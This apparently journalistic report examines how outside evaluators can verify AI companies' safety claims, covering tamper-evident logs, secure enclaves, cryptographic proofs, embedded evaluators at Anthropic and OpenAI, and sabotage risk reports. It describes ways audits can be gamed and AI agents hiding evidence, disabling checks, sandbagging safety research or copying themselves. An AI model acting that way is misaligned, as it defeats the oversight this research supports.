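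A cheaper option is a clean team, which Brundage and colleagues define as staff who have access to confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. The invented company could have its privacy lawyers and a few engineers approve the code, and forbid them to discuss it with the people who train or test the models. This would reduce the company's chance to prepare for a search. But the evaluator would have to trust the company to enforce the rule, and the clean team would still work for the company.

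The code's reviewer needs a list of acceptable grounds for refusal. Anthropic's four subjects are a good start, but a safety evaluation needs narrower wording. The rules might allow refusal only if the code could identify a user, reveal a named trade secret, expose a way around a safeguard, or exceed an agreed computing budget. The reviewer should have to point to the offending lines and suggest a change that would make them acceptable. "Research accuracy" should not be a ground for refusing code. If the company thinks a question is misleading, it can object in writing, and the evaluator can publish the objection with the result.

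Deadlines would stop a company from using delay to refuse approval. Anthropic gave its partners about 60 days to analyse their results, but mentions no deadline for its own reviews. For a search of internal transcripts, the parties might allow ten working days to review the code and five to review the output. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the code should not run automatically, because a privacy breach could harm users who had no part in the delay. Instead, the evaluator should be able to report that the company did not answer in time.

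An evaluator who disagrees with a refusal also needs a way to appeal. The intermediary could decide appeals against a clean team's refusals, but if the intermediary made the original decision, someone else would need to review it. Appeals should be quick and consider only whether the refusal fits one of the agreed grounds, so that a company can't spend months arguing about whether the evaluator's question was worth asking.

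Publishing refusals would show outsiders when these rules are failing. The evaluator might report that it submitted 12 searches, and that the company approved nine, refused two over trade secrets and left one unanswered for six weeks. The report could describe a sensitive search in general terms, such as "a search for disabled monitoring", without giving the search's exact rules. Even if the nine approved searches found no sabotage, readers might doubt that the company had kept its promise if they knew that the other three all concerned the same model.

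All of these rules depend on the company's agreement. An evaluator who objects to the terms can refuse to take part, but then nobody outside the company searches the logs. For this reason, Beers and Toner suggest legislation requiring companies to accept important research even when they would rather decline it.

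## Checking that the logs are complete and the approved code ran

The invented company has approved the evaluator's search, run it on a month of internal agent transcripts and reported no sabotage. It has also reported a clean score on its 300-run test. Both results could be misleading. Staff could have deleted or edited incriminating transcripts before the search, tested an older, better-behaved model instead of the one their colleagues use, or run code that the two sides hadn't agreed on. Beers and Toner mention deleted logs and swapped models as ways for a company to game an audit, and leave the defences to future versions of OpenMined's software.

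Each of the four has a technical remedy. The remedies differ widely in cost and in whom the evaluator has to trust.

### Altered records

The same kind of fingerprint that fixes a test protocol can also fix a log:

1. When a run ends, software computes a fingerprint of the transcript.
2. Every hour, the software joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left, called the root.
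3. The company posts the root in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions.
4. Months later, the evaluator asks for a transcript. The company supplies it, along with the few other fingerprints needed to recompute the root. If the answer differs from the posted root, someone has changed the transcript.

The evaluator needs only 20 of those other fingerprints to check one transcript among a million, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million items to one. The posted root doesn't reveal the transcripts' contents.

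Web security already depends on public logs of this type. Certificate Transparency records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and according to *Right to History* (2026) it now protects billions of them. *Right to History* also cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 KB.

Someone outside the company must hold a copy of the roots, because a company with the only copy could rewrite a transcript, recompute every fingerprint above it and present the new root as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that if an operator runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

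The fingerprint also shows only whether the transcript has changed since the fingerprint was computed. An employee could edit the transcript before then without leaving a trace, so the software should compute the fingerprint quickly and without human help. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, was designed to add less than a millisecond per event.

### Deleted records

If staff delete a transcript after the company has posted the root, the company can't produce a file that matches the fingerprint, but if they delete it earlier, there is no fingerprint to match. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes this problem from its goals. It guarantees the integrity of the events it records, but not that every event reaches the recorder.

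Evaluators can spot missing log entries if the entries are numbered in sequence. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring groups of agents, places recorders at points an agent must pass to act, such as a call to a tool, and each recorder numbers its own entries. An evaluator who sees entries 1041, 1042 and 1044 can ask what happened to 1043. But the numbering won't reveal actions taken through a channel that had no recorder.

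The evaluator therefore needs a second list of events, written by someone else. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records each approval, and the mail gateway records each delivery. A delivery that is absent from the agent's log suggests that the log is missing a record, while a logged email with no matching delivery may be made up. Financial auditors likewise distinguish completeness (every event was recorded) from occurrence (the recorded events took place).

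For the invented company, the independent index could be the list of jobs its servers started, as long as the team being checked cannot edit it. A cloud provider's bill would be more independent, because the provider wants to be paid for every hour. But a bill lists hours of use rather than individual runs, and a company that owns its data centres doesn't receive one.

The index could also be incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a check called compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates the total work done by a company's AI chips and checks whether the declared uses account for nearly all of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which the company would produce a verifiable receipt for each workload. If the receipts added up to the full capacity of its data centres, the company could show that it had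 run no other workloads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting meters on the chips to count clock cycles or measure some other sign of activity.

The totals will not match exactly, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. The report rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimates that the method could be ready in under a year.

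Even accurate accounting of chip time is much better at exposing a large secret training run than a secret test. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can account for 99% of their time. The remaining 1% is 24,000 chip-hours a day. If each sabotage run takes eight chips for an hour, a full 300-run test uses 2,400 chip-hours, so the company could run ten undeclared tests a day in the unaccounted time.

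### What a sample of 300 catches

Suppose the index lists a million agent runs, and the evaluator draws 300 at random and asks for the matching logs. If 1% of the logs are missing, the chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the evaluator has about a 95% chance of noticing. If only 20 logs are missing, the chance of noticing is 1 − (1 − 0.00002)³⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

A sample of this size is good for detecting a broken recorder, a careless retention policy or a whole team whose runs never reached the archive, but it is almost useless for detecting that someone deleted 20 transcripts because they showed sabotage. A company with something to hide would have no reason to delete as many as ten thousand. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 gaps, the evaluator would have to request about 139,000 logs.

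The evaluator can find missing logs without sampling, because a computer can compare all million run numbers in the index with those in the company's archive in seconds. Sampling is for checking that the files contain real transcripts, which requires opening them. If the company has replaced 20 transcripts with harmless fake ones, a random sample of 300 again has only a 0.6% chance of including a fake.

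The evaluator can also sample where concealment is most likely. If all 20 bad files come from 2,000 runs in which an agent could change security settings, a random sample of 300 from that group has a 96% chance of including at least one. For the company's 300-run sabotage test, the evaluator should ask for every transcript, because a single run can decide the result.

The evaluator should wait until the company has posted its roots, then draw the sample using random numbers the company can't predict. Otherwise the company could fill the gaps with forged transcripts before handing them over.

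Logs can go missing without anyone deleting them. In Zhao's example, a server loses an hour of approvals when the firm moves its storage, so the auditor can't determine whether one email had valid approval. The auditor can still reject the firm's claim, because a complete set of approval records for another period shows that a different email had no valid approval. Likewise, one authentic transcript of attempted sabotage is enough to refute a claim that there were no attempts, even if other transcripts are missing, but an evaluator needs every transcript to confirm the claim.

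### Which model and which code

Complete logs of a test don't help if the company tested the wrong model. A secure enclave, the sealed part of a chip that OpenMined used in its GPT-2 trial, can tie a score to a particular model and program. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure:

1. The enclave starts from a published program. The chip computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. This signed statement is the hardware attestation.
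2. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation. The developer then encrypts its model, and the evaluator its code and questions, so that only this enclave can open them.
3. The enclave computes fingerprints of the model, code and questions, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a second statement linking the result to those fingerprints, and the enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log.

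If staff load a different model or change a line of the code, the fingerprints won't match the agreed ones. The evaluator still has to learn which model the company uses. Schnabl and colleagues would also run the released model in an enclave and attach to each reply a signed statement that the audited model produced it. Without something similar on the invented company's internal servers, the evaluator would know that a model had passed but not whether the company was using it.

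They built a prototype on Amazon's servers with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they compressed to fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, and an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) processed 202 tokens per second at $0.12, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary compares a GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.

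At these speeds, 300 test runs of 4,096 tokens each would take nearly eight days and cost about $71 in the enclave, compared with under two hours and $1.50 on the GPU. The time is a more serious problem than the cost because real coding tasks can be much longer. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold. Compression also changed the model being tested, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU. In 2026, Google's double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed that enclaves can hold a commercial model.

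Google also uses enclaves in production to analyse private data from people's devices, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. Each device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, itself inside an enclave, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Google publishes the fingerprints of the service and the permitted programs in a transparency log, and anyone can rebuild the software from its open-source code to check that the fingerprints match. Inside the enclave, a language model can summarise each upload. The system then adds random noise to the totals so that they reveal little about any single upload. The designers wanted the system to handle billions of uploads a day.

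A developer could adapt this system to run an evaluator's approved search on its transcripts, but it would have to make two changes. First, the published rules would have to fix the exact task given to the language model, so that the evaluator can know the approved search ran. Google's rules specify the noise and how often the system may use each upload, but they omit the task because Google can guarantee privacy without fixing it. Second, the evaluator would have to match the transcripts against the independent index to find fakes, because the system doesn't stop its operator from adding them. The noise protects real users from fake uploads, but a company under audit could add thousands of harmless transcripts to lower its measured sabotage rate.

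### Trusting the chip

Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and Google are not working together. Their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the time a program takes or the length of an encrypted message. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google design that also doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or flaws in the processor. Eichner and colleagues consider physical attacks very sophisticated and know of no remedy.

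Those exclusions are more troubling in an audit, because a developer that owns its data centre has the chips in its own building. The evaluator would do better to run the enclave in a data centre that neither it nor the developer controls. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust, but then breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

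Eichner and colleagues also discuss rollback, in which an operator returns a system to an earlier state and runs it again, and forking, in which several copies run from the same starting point. A developer could use either to repeat a test until the model passed by luck, and the attestation for the passing attempt would still be genuine. To prevent this, the system must record each attempt somewhere the developer can't reset. Google's key service similarly keeps a protected count of how often the system has used each upload. Restarting the service to erase the count also destroys the keys to the data.

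### Proofs without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation gave a certain answer without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The company first publishes a fingerprint of its model's parameters. For each test question, it then supplies the model's answer and a proof that parameters with that fingerprint produce that answer. The evaluator checks the proofs and scores the answers, and needs to trust only the mathematics and the software. Some systems also depend on random numbers that their creators must destroy after setup. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which many people contribute to those numbers, and the system is secure if at least one of them was honest.

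The proofs used to be impractical for all but tiny models. South and colleagues' largest language model had 250,000 parameters. Generating one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file, although anyone could check the proof in under three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, so proving a 1,000-token reply would have taken 32 days of computing, though the company could have divided the work among many machines.

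They suggested that the provider answer first and prove its answers later, only when someone asks. A user would challenge a few answers at random, and a provider that had substituted another model would be unable to prove them. Because this method also relies on sampling, it catches a provider that often swaps models, but probably not one that does so twenty times in a million answers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extended the idea to training. In the paper's system, ZkAudit, a developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and finished model, along with a proof that training on that data produced that model. The developer can then prove that its answers to questions about the data or model are correct, though it chooses which questions to answer. An evaluator might ask whether the training data included the questions from a safety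 test.

The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, and on a small film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing an item cost $0.42 for a rough answer and $10.59 for a more precise one. Checking a set of 1,020 training images for copyrighted work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which required proving the training twice, cost $8,456. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic has withheld even from METR, and it doesn't detect manipulated training data.

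Proofs for language models now take far less computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving 512 tokens for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, took 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to fingerprint the parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, 300 runs of that length would take under eight hours and cost about $19, less than the 2025 enclave cost for a model four times the size. However, the longest text Solberg tested was 16,384 tokens, and Sable is not zero-knowledge. Repeated proofs would eventually leak a private model's parameters, so it suits models that are already public.

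Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the parameters. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, although an option checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. It would also accept a truncated reply as though the model had stopped there, so in a sabotage test, a company could end the transcript just before the sabotage.

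Both systems prove the behaviour of a modified model. They replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations that give the same answer every time, and this changes some of the output. In one comparison, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. If the company's staff use the original, the proof doesn't cover the model they use. Proving each token is also not enough for an agent test, because the company would still have to prove what the computer did when the agent ran a command and how the grader scored the test. South and colleagues found that when the code had to stay secret, results on even a simple coding benchmark were much harder to prove than results on a multiple-choice test.

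A company can save computing time by proving only part of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that computes a fingerprint of a model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the model. An evaluator who checks a few paths could still miss a change elsewhere. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits when the parties won't trust any hardware, sampled proofs for large volumes of continuous traffic, and enclaves when both sides trust the chip maker.

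| Method | Whom or what the evaluator must trust | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints in a public log | An outside holder of the roots | About 3 KB of proof for 80 million events | Certificate Transparency, with billions of certificates |
| Matching against an index | Whoever writes the index | Low for comparing run numbers; higher for metering chips | Compute accounting for AI is still a proposal |
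| Secure enclaves | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine | About 48 times a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for evaluation; Google's production system for private data |
| Cryptographic proofs | The mathematics, the software and sometimes the initial setup | 41 to 50 times the model's normal computing time for Sable | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters |

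The invented company could start with the first two methods, sending the evaluator a root every hour and letting the evaluator compare the full list of server jobs with the archive. This would not require new hardware or expose any transcripts, and it would make later deletion or editing very hard to hide. Enclaves and proofs are worth using mainly where the evaluator suspects that the company has swapped the model or the code.

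### Events nobody recorded and tests that find nothing

None of these methods covers an event that left no record. If an employee copies the model to a computer outside the company's network and tests it there, no recorder fingerprints the run, no server lists it and no enclave attests to it. Zhao includes this among the things an auditor can't establish, even from a log that passes every integrity check. AI agents may also hide evidence of their actions, so an agent should never be the only source of its own log. The highest AI Assurance Level is not yet achievable.

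Proving a test's result doesn't make the test any better. South and colleagues acknowledge that their attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then truthfully prove the score. The invented company could likewise prove a clean score on 300 tasks in which the model never had a reason to sabotage anything.

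## Placing evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working in the company's office might hear from an employee over lunch about a test that left no record. The evaluator would still need proof, but would at least know what to ask for.

### What presence adds

Evaluators inside a company can follow a lead much faster than those who submit code from outside. If a search turns up a transcript in which an agent disabled a check, the evaluator will want to know whether the agent did the same elsewhere, whether the monitor raised an alert, who read the alert and what that person did. If the company takes ten working days to review each program and five to review its output, one question takes three weeks. Each question often depends on the answer to the one before, so all four could take twelve weeks. An evaluator with a login to the same systems might answer them in an afternoon.

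Staff can also explain what the records leave out. A log may show that someone discarded a run but not why. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Evaluators working inside the company can also find records that nobody has listed for them. An outsider can request only the records they know about, and usually learns about them from the company. An evaluator browsing the internal documentation might come across a second set of test results, or runs from an abandoned test.

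METR wanted still more access for its own experiments. In its October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. With that access, an evaluator could rerun an incident with one condition changed and see whether the model still misbehaved.

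Working inside the company doesn't make its records trustworthy, because the company controls which records the evaluator can see. The evaluator would still want published fingerprints of the records to detect changes and an independent list of runs to detect omissions.

### Visits of a few days or weeks

The first exercises of 2026 were short. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a March report on this exercise.

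OpenAI held a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to Reuters, OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These researchers, too, found new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither nonprofit had verified the fixes.

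A drawback of a three-week visit is that the researchers have left by the time the company says it has fixed a problem. That is a new claim about the company's safeguards, and the researchers are best placed to check it. The findings also apply to the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while the researchers worked.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had even less time at first. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave the three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. People who expect two days will choose questions they can answer in two days, so an extension is worth less than the same time promised at the start.

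### METR at Anthropic

In October Anthropic went much further by giving six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported on 15 October. Anthropic withholds customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information (generally, confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice).

This exclusion is normal because a company that shows such material to outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. But the exclusion could matter when an evaluator asks why a company released a model. If the invented company's lawyers advised on whether a 1.4% sabotage rate broke its public promise, their advice might be the clearest record of what managers thought the promise meant.

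Using Anthropic's risk teams as the benchmark has a similar effect. METR can judge whether those teams drew sensible conclusions from their evidence, but it is less able to notice evidence that other parts of the company never gave them, unless it can also question people outside the teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. The third adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

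SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Faculty's work will include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also in talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

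The tiers link the scope of an evaluator's task to whether it needs the company's permission to report its findings, but a company could decide these separately. Requiring permission is easier to defend for SecureBio, whose subject is weapons, than it would be for an evaluator checking whether a company ran its tests on time.

### OpenAI's pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September, Altman promised employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles include allowing time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

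About a week later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. All three supported giving outside evaluators access.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes this statement alongside a *Wall Street Journal* report that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders published a longer note, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach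 of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what the breach was. They also wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

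Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to write directly to the three fired researchers with specific concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

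People outside OpenAI can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified, because the company may have evidence of serious misconduct that it is keeping private, as employers often do. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders, and OpenAI's own statements are about the handling of information.

The dismissals make an evaluator's work harder, whoever is right about them. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not which conversation or document broke the rules, will be careful around outsiders. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask when they are unsure. Clear rules would also make it easier to punish a real leak.

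### Four assessors at OpenAI

In its 9 October note, OpenAI said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts. It announced the first four on 16 November. In the announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

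Apollo Research has the longest stated engagement, at four months, and will examine its four claims about subversion in two stages. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and change its searches as it learns more. It can sample checkpoints, rollouts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

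Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests will begin in early December. Transluce will have privileged access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will be able to read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They will also be able to use some of their own tools and tests. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would provide information on how it uses test results in its release decisions.

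Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some findings.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Two people, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Accompanied on site; OpenAI's devices only |
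| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people; no end date reported | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert controls and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviours and intervention records | Interviewees need OpenAI's approval; OpenAI may withhold material on three grounds |
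| METR at OpenAI | No figures reported | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Sampled checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Nothing outside the run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
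| Goodfire at OpenAI | No figures reported | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems | Work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

### Whether the terms meet the pledge

Two of the four assessors describe less access than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo writes of "scoped rules of access". OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the task of a third assessor, METR, is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

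Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Balesni wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already publicly promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

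The rules on interviews are perhaps the most serious restriction. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This lets the company protect its secrets, but an employee who wants to report a hidden test can't do so in confidence. After the October dismissals, few are likely to try. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

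Without access to Slack, assessors also miss what employees tell one another. Messages sent on the day of a bad test result would be useful evidence of whether staff took it seriously, because they would have been written before anyone knew that an outsider would ask. The full archive would also contain salaries, medical news and legal advice, so a company has good reason not to open all of it. It could instead let assessors search the channels used by the testing and release teams.

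OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the company is giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI expects its relationships with assessors to deepen, and links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

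Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Transluce needs the tests and their transcripts to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good, and reading the company's internal chat would add little. METR may learn more from studying one training run thoroughly than from skimming ten. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step. Most employees can't open every file either, so evaluators' access should be compared with that of an employee doing the same job, as METR suggested.

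But the November assessments don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job. At Anthropic, METR can report on the company's practices. If the invented company allowed only work like the November assessments, an evaluator might learn that the sabotage test was weak and still not know whether staff had used a model that failed it. Transluce's planned work in 2027 on how results inform releases would come closer to checking a company's practices.

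Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. Different tasks call for different records, so the stronger objection is that OpenAI alone decides whether to grant an assessor's request for more. Transluce can at least take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

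### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Both companies choose who evaluates them, which experts cited by Reuters regard as a threat to independence. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns or conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out a researcher known for asking awkward questions. The company should therefore give the evaluator a written reason for each rejection.

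Most of the nonprofits avoid taking payment from AI companies. METR says in *Featured Research*, on its website, that it takes no compensation for its evaluation work, although AI companies supply access and tokens. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

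Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the embedded work led by Faculty, while the nonprofits in talks with Anthropic would use their own funding. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard if its share of the joint business is significant. A harsh report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that Accenture also profits from. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding evaluators are not yet settled.

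Goodfire's independence is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that helps OpenAI debug its models would be a poor choice to judge whether the debugging worked, though its research could still make the models safer.

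Unpaid evaluators depend on the companies too, because without access they have little to study. METR is especially dependent, since much of its work requires cooperation from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also depend on METR to some extent. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and an account of the summer exercise at OpenAI, while its six staff were starting work at Anthropic. Few other organisations could replace it quickly, so a company that excluded METR would attract attention.

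METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have twelve evaluators between them. Wang guessed in a post that the 1,386 signatories of a petition on slowing AI development made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which would mean those labs employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. Even if her guess is far off, twelve evaluators can't attend most of the meetings where staff decide what to test, so they have to pick a few decisions to follow closely.

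Companies also worry that evaluators will later take what they have learned to a rival. OpenAI's November protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which bar someone from certain jobs for a set time after an assignment ends. A ban on joining rivals protects secrets, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under assessment has a reason to go easy on it. To protect independence, the ban would have to cover that company as well. Long bans on both would discourage people from becoming evaluators, because AI developers are the main employers of people with these skills. Applying the ban to whole organisations would be worse still, since METR would have to choose between working with Anthropic and working with OpenAI.

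## Comparing a developer's safety claims with its internal evidence

Evaluators with access to a company's records can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion of the company's safety case. They can also build their own case by identifying what might go wrong and looking for evidence for and against each possibility.

Suppose the invented company writes that sabotage is unlikely because its model sabotaged only 2 of 300 test runs and an automated monitor reads every transcript. A critic would ask for the 300 runs and for proof that the monitor reads every transcript. The company has already gathered much of the evidence, so the critic can concentrate on the weak points. But a critic can easily overlook what the company left out. If the same model also maintains the monitor's code and the company doesn't mention this, the critic will find no hint of it in the argument.

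An evaluator who built a separate case would be more likely to ask who maintains the monitor. But outsiders know the company's systems less well than its staff do. They may spend weeks on a danger that a safeguard already prevents, or never request an important record because they don't know it exists. METR has tried both kinds of review, and in each the evaluator has to trust the company about anything they can't check.

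### Anthropic's pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's deployed models carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. They wrote the report as practice for ones that the company's safety framework might later require. It defines sabotage more broadly than the invented company's test does, as any action that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model deliberately doing safety research badly, poisoning its successors' training data, or running copies of itself without permission.

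Anthropic based its case on three general claims about Claude Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

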